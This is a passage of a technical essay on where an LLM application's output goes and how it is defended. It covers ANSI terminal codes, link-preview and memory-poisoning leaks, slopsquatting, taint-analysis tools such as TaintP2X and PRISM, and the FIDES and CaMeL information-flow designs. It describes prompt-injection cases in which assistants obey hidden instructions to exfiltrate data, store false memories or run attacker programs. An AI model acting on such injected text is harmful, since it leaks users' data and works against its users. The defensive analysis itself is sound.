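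The company could avoid this by removing disallowed images and links on the server, before any client receives the reply. Each client should still have its own rule, because the server's filter may miss notation that a client supports, as happened with EchoLeak.

Terminals, the text windows in which developers type commands, interpret certain character sequences, called ANSI escape codes, as instructions to change colours, move the cursor or otherwise alter the display. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that many models can output the control character that begins these sequences. According to Rehberger, the possible results include leaked data, a disrupted display and text copied to the user's clipboard.

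Coding assistants have made this more relevant because many run in a terminal. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line assistant, and found that it did not filter escape codes from tools' descriptions or output. An attacker who supplies a tool could use these codes to hide malicious instructions in the tool's description.

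Terminal output can also have effects outside the terminal window. Pelaseyed (2026), in *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard*, found that affected versions of Warp, a terminal program, let any text printed in them read or overwrite the clipboard without the user's permission. The text could come from a remote computer, from content that an agent had fetched or from the agent itself. Reading the clipboard can expose passwords, which people often copy. Overwriting it may do harm later, when the user unknowingly pastes the replacement text into another program.

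The usual defense is to replace each control character with visible characters, which the terminal displays instead of executing. Rehberger mentions caret notation, a long-standing way to do this. The assistant's developers should make the replacement themselves because they can't know which terminal a customer will use.

A code editor may contain both a terminal and a chat panel that renders Markdown, so its developers need the controls for both. GitHub Copilot Chat, which runs in editors, was one of the eleven products Rehberger covered.

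### Notifications and link previews

When someone posts a link in Slack, Discord or Teams, the software may contact the linked site to show a preview. Rehberger points out that an attacker can use this to steal data from a conversation by having a model put the data into the link's address. Nobody has to click the link or read the message.

The request comes from the chat software, so the content rules on the assistant's own web page don't apply to it. An employee who copies a reply into Teams also sends the text to a new sink, which is missing from the workplace assistant's twelve-row inventory and would have no arrow in a diagram of the application. Developers can turn off previews for messages the application posts itself, but for text that employees copy, they can only clean the links before the reply appears.

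Rehberger cites a 2023 post for the preview attack, but his survey has no equivalent case for phone notifications. The risk with notifications is simpler, since anyone near a locked phone may read them. The workplace assistant's length limit helps little, because a password or a customer's name is short enough to fit. Sending a fixed sentence such as "Your task has finished" avoids the problem with very little loss to employees.

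### Memory

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) documents three flaws in Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis, a data-security company, reported them to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. The company had seen no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack.

A user triggered the memory flaw by asking Copilot to summarise a web page. Copilot retrieved the whole page, including text that the page's author had hidden from human readers. The model treated some of the hidden text as instructions and called Copilot's internal memory interface to save what the attacker had written. It then gave the user a normal-looking summary.

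Copilot then included the attacker's note in later conversations. Varonis reports that the note had no expiry date and would survive a password change, a logout or a move to a new device. The user could remove it only by finding and deleting it in the memory settings. In one test, the researchers stored a statement that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. A user who later asked Copilot about that vulnerability could get false reassurance without any data leaving the account.

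Another of the three flaws involved a different sink, Copilot's ordinary feature for reading web pages. An attacker's prompt could make Copilot search connected services such as Gmail, put the results into a web address, and request that address. The remaining flaw, which let a prepared link open Copilot and run the prompt immediately, concerned a source. Filing the whole discovery under "CoSnitch" would obscure the need for separate controls on the page fetcher and the memory. UNU lists a single identifier, CVE-2026-24301, for the disclosure.

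The report shows that the memory attack worked, but Varonis gives no success rate, so its reliability is unknown. Varonis also claims that a memory write leaves nothing for security tools to detect. The company sells data-monitoring products, which is a reason for some caution about this claim. The claim concerns what customers can see, and Microsoft may have its own records.

A designer could require the user's approval before the assistant saves a note. Rehberger reports that OpenAI decided against this for ChatGPT's memory. Frequent approval requests annoy people, who learn to accept them without reading. The application could instead ask only when the conversation includes outside material, such as a web page or a stranger's email. If it also records each note's source, its operators can delete every note that came from a malicious page.

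### Files and settings that other software loads

A reply in an exported file can take effect later, when a different program opens the file. According to an online guide by cloudstreet-dev, some PDF generators fetch external images and other resources while creating the file. If the workplace assistant offered PDF export, a conversation could leak during the export even if the web page had correctly refused to load the same image. The guide describes a similar risk for conversation summaries sent by email, since the recipient's mail program may load images by default. It doesn't document an attack on a particular product, so the main reason to include exports is that they share the same mechanism as other renderers.

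A better-documented example is that coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of the invented names in a public package registry. If a developer accepts the suggestion, the package manager downloads the attacker's code. OWASP calls this "slopsquatting", according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*.

The attacker doesn't need to inject instructions or have any contact with the model, because the model makes an ordinary mistake and the package manager acts on it. A search that only follows hostile text from its source would miss this sink. The developer's company can limit installations to packages it has approved, or have someone check every new package name.

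Settings are a related risk. Rehberger describes Chat with Code, a ChatGPT plugin that could change GitHub repositories. He showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT use the plugin to turn private repositories public. GitHub then made the code available to everyone because the permission setting had changed, although the page never received the code directly. OpenAI removed the plugin.

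In that case, a check on tool calls could have required confirmation. Such a check would be harder to apply to a coding agent that may edit any file in a project, since some of those files may contain settings that an editor or build system loads automatically. The agent's file tool handles a change to such a file like any other edit, so the developer has to list the settings files and protect them separately.

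### Logs, dashboards and approval prompts

The program that displays a log interprets its text, though developers often treat the log as a safe record. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35651* describes a flaw in versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 of OpenClaw, an agent that asks its user to approve certain actions. Control characters in a tool's title could reach both the approval prompt and the permission log, where a terminal would interpret them and show something misleading. The text came from a tool's description, so the example shows that the display is dangerous but not that a model's output would reach it.

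The vulnerability has a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10, which seems fair for a flaw that changes what someone sees. Its importance depends on what else relies on the display, and several controls in the table rely on a person noticing a bad action and refusing it. If an attacker can alter the approval prompt, the person may approve one action while reading a description of another.

A safer prompt would take the action's name and destination from the program that will carry it out, and encode any other text before showing it. The same encoding should apply to logs, including the workplace assistant's.

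### Databases, shells and browsers

Some consumers, such as databases, are built to execute the text they receive. For databases, OWASP recommends parameterised queries, which send values separately from the command so that a value cannot become a command. This works when a developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, but it does not help when the model writes the entire query, because an instruction to delete a table is then part of the command.

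The database account that a feature uses should have only the rights the feature needs. HackerDNA cites OWASP's example of a feature that only reads data but connects through an account that can also update and delete records. The company, which trains security testers, considers such excessive access the most common pattern in the deployments it has tested. That is one firm's experience, but limiting an account's rights is a familiar remedy and does not depend on recognising malicious text.

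Shells, which run typed commands, allow an even wider range of effects. In 2024 Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Computer Use, a feature that lets the model operate a computer. The model read a short request on a web page to download and start a program. It did so, and the program gave the attacker control of the machine.

Running commands on an isolated, disposable machine limits the damage to files. Its network access needs separate attention, because the machine can still send data to a stranger even if it fully protects the host computer. Blocking web requests may leave other routes open. For instance, the machine may still look up hostnames, and a hostname can carry data to whoever answers the lookup.

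In a browser, the comparable danger is cross-site scripting. Rehberger cites an attack on DeepSeek's chat service in which text from the model ran as a script and let an attacker take over the user's account. Developers can prevent this by encoding the output so that the browser displays a script as text instead of running it. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy as a second barrier. To prevent leaks, the policy must restrict images as well as scripts, because an image request can send data out without running a script.

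### Other agents

An agent that reads a model's output can use its own tools in response. OWASP describes a hypothetical chatbot whose replies go unchecked to an extension with administrative functions. The developer intended those functions for a different, more privileged model, but the extension wrongly trusts the chatbot's text because it came from another part of the system, and it shuts down for maintenance.

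In Rehberger's tests, Microsoft 365 Copilot followed instructions in emails. Copilot would read an email from the workplace assistant the same way as one from a person. Rehberger also found that an attacker could write instructions that took effect only when a particular person's Copilot read them, since Copilot has access to its user's name and job title. A team that tests such a message with an ordinary account might see nothing wrong.

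Two components can also trigger each other in a loop. Rehberger considered a tool whose result tells the model to call the same tool again, and found that ChatGPT stopped after ten calls. A limit on one agent may not stop a loop between two agents in different companies' products, because each might treat every message as a new task.

The sending application can reduce the risk by passing fixed fields instead of free text, as with the ticketing system. It usually can't control what the receiving agent's tools are allowed to do. Whoever runs the receiving agent decides that, and should treat the message as outside input even when it comes from a colleague's system.

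### The objection that catalogues look backwards

A catalogue of failures contains only what has already gone wrong, and it can be slow to add known problems. Rehberger's 2024 survey included terminals, and Trail of Bits published its Claude Code finding in April 2025, but OWASP's list did not explicitly cover terminals until August 2026. Until then, a team that relied on the list would have had no reminder to check them.

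Public records also omit many attacks. OWASP's 2026 ranking drew on 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Whatever the reason, the counts are a poor guide to which sinks are dangerous. They are probably especially incomplete for internal software such as the company's ticketing system, which outside researchers can seldom examine.

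Arranging the catalogue by consumer answers part of the objection, because most of the dangerous behaviour is older than LLM applications. Embrace The Red refers readers to David Leadbeater's DEF CON 31 talk on terminal security, which has "60 Years of Escaping" in its title. A team that had listed the terminal as a consumer could have learned about escape codes from that talk before anyone had demonstrated the attack with a model.

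The team can use the same arrangement for new features. If the workplace assistant starts writing calendar invitations, the team can add a row, even though the table has no calendar attack, and look up what calendar programs do with an invitation's description. These programs may display links, put reminders on a lock screen and email the text to guests outside the company, whose own assistants may read it. Most of the necessary controls are already in other rows.

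This method depends on someone naming the calendar program first. The table has a row for programs that read exported files, but the team can't use it to discover the script a colleague in accounting wrote last month to read the assistant's exports every night.

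## Finding sinks by analysing the code

An application needs code to put a model's reply in a database, a file or an email. An analysis tool can find that code even if the developer who wrote it has left and the data-flow diagrams omit it, and can repeat the search after every change to the program. Researchers have adapted an old technique, static taint analysis, for this purpose.

### How static taint analysis works

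Static analysis examines a program without running it. Taint analysis marks data from chosen places and follows the mark to see where the data goes. The combination works as follows:

1. The developer or the toolmaker lists the sources, which are functions that bring in untrusted data, such as one that reads a web form.
2. They list the sinks, which are functions that could do harm with such data, such as one that runs a database command.
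3. They write propagation rules. For example, if the program joins a marked piece of text to an unmarked one, the result carries the mark. Other rules remove the mark, for instance when a function has made the data safe.
4. The tool applies the rules throughout the program and reports each path from a source to a sink, with the lines of code along the way.

In code analysis, a sink is a function call. This is narrower than an output sink, because the code may contain the call that sends a reply to a browser but not what the browser then does with it.

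Suppose the company adds a search box to the workplace assistant so that support staff can look up old complaints. The model picks out the name of the product, and the program places it in a database query:

```python
question = request.form["question"]
prompt = "Name the product in this question: " + question
product = model.complete(prompt)
query = "SELECT * FROM complaints WHERE product = '" + product + "'"
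rows = database.execute(query)
```

The first line reads a web form, so the tool marks `question`. The second line joins the question to some fixed text, so the tool also marks `prompt`. If the third line preserves the mark, it passes from `product` to `query` and then to `database.execute`, and the tool reports the whole path because `database.execute` is on the list of sinks. The developer can fix the problem with a parameterised query, which the tool's rules classify as safe.

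### The gap at the model

A tool needs either a function's code or a summary of which inputs affect its result to carry a mark across a call to it. The tool has neither for the call on the third line of the example, because the work happens inside the model.

One option is to drop the mark at the model call. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, report that the established analysis tools CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's reply, so they would miss the path from the reply to the database. Psalm, a PHP analyser, stops even earlier. According to its *TaintedLlmPrompt* documentation, it treats the prompt as a sink and warns when a user's input can reach it. This warning is useful for prompt injection but doesn't show where the reply goes.

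The other option is to mark the whole reply whenever the prompt contains marked data. This finds the path in the example, but it also flags replies that the untrusted data barely affected. A model that reads a long email and answers only "yes" or "no" gives an attacker much less control over the reply than one that repeats the email word for word.

### Early searches for dangerous paths

The database example resembles one of the first paths researchers studied. In 2023, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues examined LangChain, a library for building LLM applications (*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, 2025). LangChain's ready-made database chatbot asked the model to write an entire SQL query, ran it, and gave the model the results so that it could answer the user.

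The researchers built a small job-listing site around this chatbot and gave it a database account with full rights. They tried seven attacks 30 times each with GPT-3.5, using two versions of the chatbot where possible. With LangChain's standard prompt, a plain English request was enough to change a record. Adding restrictions to the prompt did not prevent the attacks. In some attacks, the attacker stored text in the database that took effect when another user asked the chatbot a question. Every attack succeeded in all 30 attempts, except one of these indirect attacks, which succeeded 60% of the time against one version.

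GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. But the path from the model's reply to the database is part of the program, so replacing the model does not remove it. The defences Pedro and colleagues tested include restricting the database account's permissions.

LLMSmith, a tool from 2024, automated part of the search. It used lightweight static analysis to find routes from user input to functions that execute code, then tried to exploit them with prompts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) report in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that it found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and that 11 of the vulnerabilities received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue.

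Some code is hard to analyse in this way because the model chooses which tool to call while the program is running. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that keeps its tools in a list. The program looks up the tool named in the model's reply and calls its `run` function, so an analyser cannot easily determine from the code which tool that will be. One of the tools in the example passed part of its input to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code.

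AgentFuzz analyses the code and also runs the application. It first uses static analysis to find chains of function calls that end at a sink on its list. A language model reads the names of the functions in a chain and writes a request that should lead the agent to use them. AgentFuzz sends the request, measures how close the program came to the sink, revises the request and tries again. This repeated testing with changing inputs is called fuzzing.

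AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 popular open-source agents it tested. Liu and colleagues confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, and existing approaches had missed 24 of them. A working exploit is better evidence than a path traced in the code, but someone must first get each application running, and any sink that the test requests don't reach stays unconfirmed.

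### Starting from the reply

A designer making an inventory can avoid much of the difficulty of tracking marked data through the model by starting the mark at the model's reply. The inventory must include every place the model's text goes, whether or not a stranger influenced that text. In the search box example, the tool would mark `product` without considering `question`.

The tool *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of 97 functions that call a model and 236 sink functions, which run commands or code, read or write files, query databases, or make network requests. Developers often wrap the model call in a function of their own, so it also uses a language model to find these wrappers. Across 4,772 open-source projects, the tool found 79 real paths with the fixed list alone and 95 with the wrappers added.

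The same search produced 168 false paths. A language model then reviewed all 263 paths and kept 114, of which 78 were real. The tool's final results included 101 paths in 75 projects, and 74 of them led to functions that run code or commands. By publication, developers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

He and colleagues also compared three tools on 35 known vulnerabilities. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7. These totals do not rank the tools fairly, because the tools could not all analyse the same cases. AgentFuzz could analyse only 12, mainly because it needs a working application, and LLMSmith could analyse only the 22 cases of code injection. On those 22, TaintP2X found 18, one more than LLMSmith. Most of TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith came from having database, file and network functions on its list of sinks.

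An inventory would also need to keep some paths that TaintP2X discards. The tool skips a reply if the prompt consists entirely of fixed text, since no attacker can influence the reply through the prompt. This rule suits a search for injection flaws, but an inventory that followed it would miss a program that installs packages whose names the model has invented.

### PRISM and the inputs that survive

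Once a designer knows the sinks, it helps to know which inputs can influence the text that reaches them. Xu and colleagues propose PRISM, a method meant to supply the missing summary of a model call. It makes its prediction before the program runs, unlike FIDES, which labels data during a run. Sightline and NeuroTaint are also meant to follow data through the model.

PRISM works on placeholders, the gaps in a prompt that the program fills with values such as a user's question. It compares the value that went in with the reply that came out, and assigns one or more of 25 labels. The labels cover five levels of survival:

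| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The exact words | The answer repeats a phrase from the question |
| 3 | The meaning | A translation |
| 2 | The main points | A two-sentence summary of a long document |
| 1 | A single judgment | A product review becomes a score |
| 0 | Nothing visible | The model ignores the value or refuses the request |

Some labels also describe the form of the reply, which may be ordinary language, structured data, or something a program can execute.

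Four of the labels mean that the value did not get through: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the necessary capability, or refused. If $N$ is the set of these four labels and $L(p)$ is the set of labels on a placeholder $p$, the rule is:

$$\mathrm{reach}(p) \iff L(p) \not\subseteq N$$

PRISM assumes that a value reaches the reply unless all its labels are among those four, and it marks the reply as tainted if any tainted value reaches it. This is cautious, since even a review reduced to a one-digit score counts as reaching the reply. In the search box example, the product's name passes through unchanged, so the taint mark passes from `prompt` to `product`.

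To develop the labels, the researchers collected 8,119 pairs of values and replies based on open-source Python programs. A software agent chose a plausible value for each placeholder and ran the prompt, so the pairs don't come from observing the programs in use. Three language models then labelled every pair by majority vote. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was 0.72 on a sample that two people also labelled. In 7% of all pairs, nothing from the value reached the reply.

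The main test used the files containing a dangerous sink from a random tenth of the programs, which gave 62 files and 353 pairs of a placeholder and a sink. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the placeholder could get text to the sink, and the majority answered yes for 110 pairs, in 22 vulnerable files. In seven of these files the model's text could run as code, in seven as a database command and in five as a shell command. In two files the text could set an address for the server to contact, and in one it could reach an unsafe data loader.

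PRISM first removes the placeholders that do not reach the reply. A language model then traces the code from the reply to the sink. The table compares this method with always answering yes and with giving a model all the material, including the prompt and reply, but no labels. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to every combination | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
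| GPT-5.5 without labels | 69.4% | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek without labels, the best of four models | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM's scores were similar when three other models traced the code, with F1 between 78.6% and 80.5%. The results are good, but comparing them with a baseline that answers yes to everything does not show how much the labels help. That baseline is weak because it ignores whether the program sends the reply to the sink at all. A better baseline would mark every reply as tainted and then trace the code as PRISM does, but the paper does not report that test. If only about 7% of placeholders are blocked, the labels may contribute much less than the tracing.

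The paper's error counts also conflict with its scores. The paper reports 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, but the scores for PRISM with GPT-5.5 imply 7 missed flows and 39 false alarms.

A more basic problem is that the labels describe what a model did with one ordinary value, while an attacker would choose a value that the model is unlikely to ignore. In the test, the reviewers judged that an attacker's text could reach the sink in four of 30 combinations labelled as ignored. Software that relies on these labels to rule out paths could therefore miss a dangerous one.

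The labels seem safer for deciding what to check first. Over 85% of the combinations involving generated code or shell commands were dangerous, compared with none of the 11 involving general summaries. A team could start with the prompts that ask for code.

PRISM also correctly classified 12 examples from the OpenClaw agent, which were six vulnerabilities before and after their fixes. This is encouraging because OpenClaw is written in a different programming language, but the set is small. In another test, the researchers worked backwards from prompts to the code that fed them, and used the labels to remove code behind ignored values. They report that this reduced the code to read by an average of 23% in 14 files, but the reduction over all 295 files was only 1.1%.

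### Familiar flaws with a model in front

Most of the sinks in these studies were dangerous before anyone connected a model to them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight classic web vulnerabilities that an attacker could reach through an LLM application. They found documented cases of five and constructed the other three by analogy. In their analysis, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. This supports reusing the sink lists already in security tools.

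In a documented cross-site scripting attack on DeepSeek's chat service, the prompt contained the script in encoded form, and the model decoded it. A filter that searched the prompt for a recognisable script would probably have missed it. Marking the whole reply as untrusted would work better, if the analysis includes the code that displays the page. If an application saves such a reply as a ticket or report, the script may run later in someone else's browser.

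A database is a sink that can leak data even when the query contains no dangerous command. In one case, a shop's public chatbot took an order number from a customer's message and looked up the order without checking who was asking. It gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details. A parameterised query would not have prevented this, because the order number was a valid value. A taint tool that treats parameterised queries as safe would therefore report nothing.

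Similar flaws are common in the programs that supply agents with tools. Many applications connect to these programs, called MCP servers, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Of these, 43 (81%) involved untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation, and 27 of the 43 let an attacker inject commands. Because the collection includes only reported flaws, the proportions may partly reflect what security researchers know how to look for.

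The average repair of these flaws changed about 204 lines of code in three files and came 37 days after disclosure. Of the 41 repaired flaws that the researchers classified, four were still exploitable. Shi and colleagues propose adding warnings to each tool's description and having the model reconsider its calls. With GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate in tests from 63.9% to 0.13%. But the vulnerable code stays in place, so the protection depends on the model continuing to refuse the attacks.

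MCP also splits the path between two programs. The assistant's code has the tool's name, description and arguments, while the code that runs the command is on the server. An analyst who examines only the assistant can't see what happens to the arguments after they are sent, and one who examines only the server can't tell that a model wrote them.

### What remains outside the analysis

Code analysis does not remove the dependence on human memory as intended, because someone still has to write the list of sinks. Comparing LLMSmith with TaintP2X shows how much this list matters. TaintP2X has a longer list than LLMSmith, but none of its 101 reported paths ends in a browser, a log viewer or an assistant's memory.

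If the company ran such a tool on the workplace assistant, it would probably find the web search and the exported file. It might well miss ordinary replies, because returning text to a user is not normally a dangerous operation. The team could add the functions that return replies, write logs and save memory notes to the tool's list, but only if it had already thought of them.

A broader approach would be to list every function that can send data out of the program, whether or not it looks dangerous. Programs usually write to files, databases and networks through a limited number of libraries, so this list is easier to complete than a list of everything that could go wrong. The results would include many harmless paths, which is acceptable for an inventory but tiresome for someone looking for vulnerabilities.

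Even with a perfect list, the analysis can't show what happens outside the code it covers. In EchoLeak, the client fetched the image, so someone reading only the server's code would have seen text returned to a user, as intended. The company could also analyse its own web page and phone app, though these may use different programming languages and need different tools. It can't normally analyse Slack, a customer's mail program or the push notification service. It could analyse the script that accounting uses to read the assistant's exports, but only after learning that the script exists.

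### Drawing the diagram from the code

Code analysis could improve the data-flow diagrams that designers draw by hand. For each call that sends the model's text out of the program, a tool could draw an arrow to the file, database table or web address that receives it. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) does something similar on a smaller scale by extracting the links through which one of an agent's tools can pass data to another. About 96% of the links it extracted were correct, but this figure does not measure how many it missed.

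The team could then compare the extracted diagram with its own. Any arrow missing from the team's diagram may be a forgotten sink. If an arrow is only in the team's diagram, it may lead from another company's software or from a feature that nobody built.

Extracted diagrams could also help connect programs that belong to different teams. The table of complaint summaries would appear in both the assistant's diagram and the ticketing system's, so a tool could match the table by name and join the two halves of the path to a customer's inbox.

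## Checking labels at the sinks while the agent runs

An application needs many of the paths that code analysis finds. For example, the workplace assistant has to be able to send email. Whether a particular message is safe depends on what it contains, who will receive it and what led the assistant to send it, which cannot be determined from the code alone.

Information-flow control (IFC) checks at run time whether data may reach a sink. It attaches a label to each piece of data and a policy to each sink, and ordinary code, not the model, compares the two. An attacker who hijacks the model can still make it request a forbidden flow, but the code blocks the request.

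*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner built at Microsoft that checks labels at the sinks while the agent runs. The paper contrasts it with trained refusals and filters, which stop an attack only with some probability. Information-flow control also reduces what a team has to find in advance, because a check at a sink covers every route to it. The team needs a complete list of sinks but not of the paths to them.

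The design assumes that the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. An attacker can alter the data that tools fetch, such as the text of an email or web page, and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted.

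The labels form a lattice, which means they have an order and a rule for combining them. The order, written $\sqsubseteq$, runs from less to more restrictive, so public $\sqsubseteq$ secret and trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted. The combining rule, called the join and written $\sqcup$, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, text derived from a trusted document and an untrusted one is labeled untrusted.

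Labels can also list people. Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe may read a budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract. If the assistant summarises the two documents together, only people who may read both should see the summary, so the join keeps the names that appear in both groups:

$$\{\text{Alice}, \text{Ben}, \text{Chloe}\} \sqcup \{\text{Ben}, \text{Chloe}, \text{Dev}\} = \{\text{Ben}, \text{Chloe}\}$$

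For integrity, the join is the union of the groups. If the same people could edit the two documents, any of the four might have influenced the summary. In both cases, labels become more restrictive as the program combines data, sometimes more than necessary.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The trusted action rule lets a tool with serious consequences run only if trusted data led to the call. The permitted flow rule lets a tool send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The permitted flow rule does not prevent prompt injection by itself, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked assistant can send data only to people already entitled to it.

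### The FIDES planning loop

At each turn, an agent's planner takes the latest message and chooses one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with a reply to the user. FIDES carries labels through the loop as follows:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and public, unless the developer chooses another label.
2. When the planner queries the model, the model's answer receives the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. This is cautious, since FIDES cannot tell which parts of the prompt affected the answer.
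3. When the model requests a tool, the code checks the labels on the call and its arguments against that tool's policy. If the check fails, the tool does not run.
4. If the tool runs, its result receives a label that covers the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Any data the tool may have written receives the same label.
5. When the planner finishes, the reply carries a label too, although FIDES by default treats replies as harmless and does not check them.

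For a tool $f$ with arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the label on the result is:

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \sqcup \ell_{a_1} \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_{a_n} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call the tool, $R(f)$ is the set of stored items the tool may read, and $\tau(x)$ is the label on item $x$.

A planner that only did this would be secure but not very useful. Once it added a stranger's email to the conversation, every later answer from the model would be untrusted, and the assistant could no longer do anything that required a trusted call.

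### Hidden variables and the quarantined model

FIDES avoids much of this problem by keeping restricted data out of the conversation. If a tool returns data with a label more restrictive than the conversation's, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call, where the code replaces it with the real data and its label, so a trusted call can carry an untrusted argument.

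Copying data by name is enough to forward an email but not to summarise one. To summarise an email, the planner sends the data to a quarantined model, which has no tools and cannot see the main conversation. The model's answer goes into another variable. Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

For some requests, the planner's next step depends on what the data contains. When Dana, an employee, asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of her last three emails proposes a meeting, the planner has to find out whether one does. It could open the variable that holds the emails, but that would make the conversation untrusted. FIDES offers a narrower option, in which the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, or choose from a fixed list.

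The label then also records the answer's type. The types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers through fixed lists to free text. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes/no answer but reject untrusted free text. An attacker might still cause an unwanted event, but a choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, too few to encode a new instruction.

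### One request through the workplace assistant

Dana asks the assistant to summarise the last three emails about the Harbour project and send the summary to Omar, her manager. Her colleagues Lee and Mei each wrote one of the emails. A stranger wrote the other, which contains hidden instructions to send Dana's mail to an outside address. All three senders addressed their emails to both Dana and Omar.

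Suppose the assistant infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, as in the FIDES tests. Then only Dana and Omar may read all three emails.

| Step | Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana makes the request | Request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Model asks to search mail | Tool call | Trusted | Anyone |
| Mail tool returns three emails | `#emails`, hidden from the planner's model | Untrusted | Dana, Omar |
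| Model asks for a summary of `#emails` | Call to the quarantined model | Trusted | Anyone |
| Quarantined model answers | `#summary`, hidden from the planner's model | Untrusted | Dana, Omar |
| Model asks to send `#summary` to Omar | Tool call and recipient | Trusted | Anyone |
| | Body of the message | Untrusted | Dana, Omar |
| Planner finishes | "I've sent the summary to Omar." | Trusted | Anyone |

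The code checks the outgoing message just before sending it. The message goes out because Omar may read the summary and trusted data led to the call. The stranger's instructions reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send mail, but they could still spoil the summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments, but it would also block accurate summaries of outside mail.

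Suppose the planner's model opens `#emails` and follows the stranger's instructions. The conversation is now untrusted, and only Dana and Omar may read data derived from it. When the model tries to send Dana's mail to the outside address, the call fails both rules and the code blocks it. FIDES's email policy would still allow a message to Omar, because he may read everything in it. The stranger could therefore use the assistant to send Omar a false message from Dana.

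### CaMeL's separate program

CaMeL, another system from 2025, applies the Dual LLM pattern differently. Its privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program for the whole task (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). An interpreter runs the program, which can send untrusted text to a quarantined model. For Dana's request, the program would search her mail, get a summary and send it to Omar.

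This separates control flow from data flow. Control flow is the choice and order of steps, which the program fixes before any outside text arrives. An email can affect which existing branch runs, but it cannot add a step. Data flow is the movement of values through those steps. An attacker can still influence the values, for instance by making the quarantined model extract the wrong account number from an invoice.

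According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a policy when the program calls a tool.

FIDES instead plans one action at a time and keeps restricted tool results in variables hidden from the model. The model can open a variable and change its plan, but it then has fewer tools available. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) notes that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results in this way. A request to do whatever an email asks is difficult for both systems. CaMeL's model has to write the steps before the email has been read, while FIDES can read the email but may then lack the tools to carry out the steps.

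CaMeL also needs its own interpreter, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's restricted form of Python does not let programs define functions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that FIDES has a formal guarantee for its fixed planning loop, while CaMeL is more flexible because it runs whatever program the model writes, but has no comparable theorem.

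Labels help only if they stay attached to the data as it moves. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, connected three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. One agent coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent notifications. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

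The database agent and the coordinator both handled this instruction as data. But the coordinator put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent then added a step to its program that emailed the data to the attacker. The system as a whole let untrusted data into planning even though each agent had kept it out of its own.

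The experiment used no data policies, so it tests only CaMeL's separation of control flow, not all of its checks. The proposed remedy sends untrusted values to the next agent through a separate channel. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% with the new channel. The benchmark's ordinary attacks rarely exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. A designer who lists another agent as a consumer should therefore record whether labels reach it along with the text.

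### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

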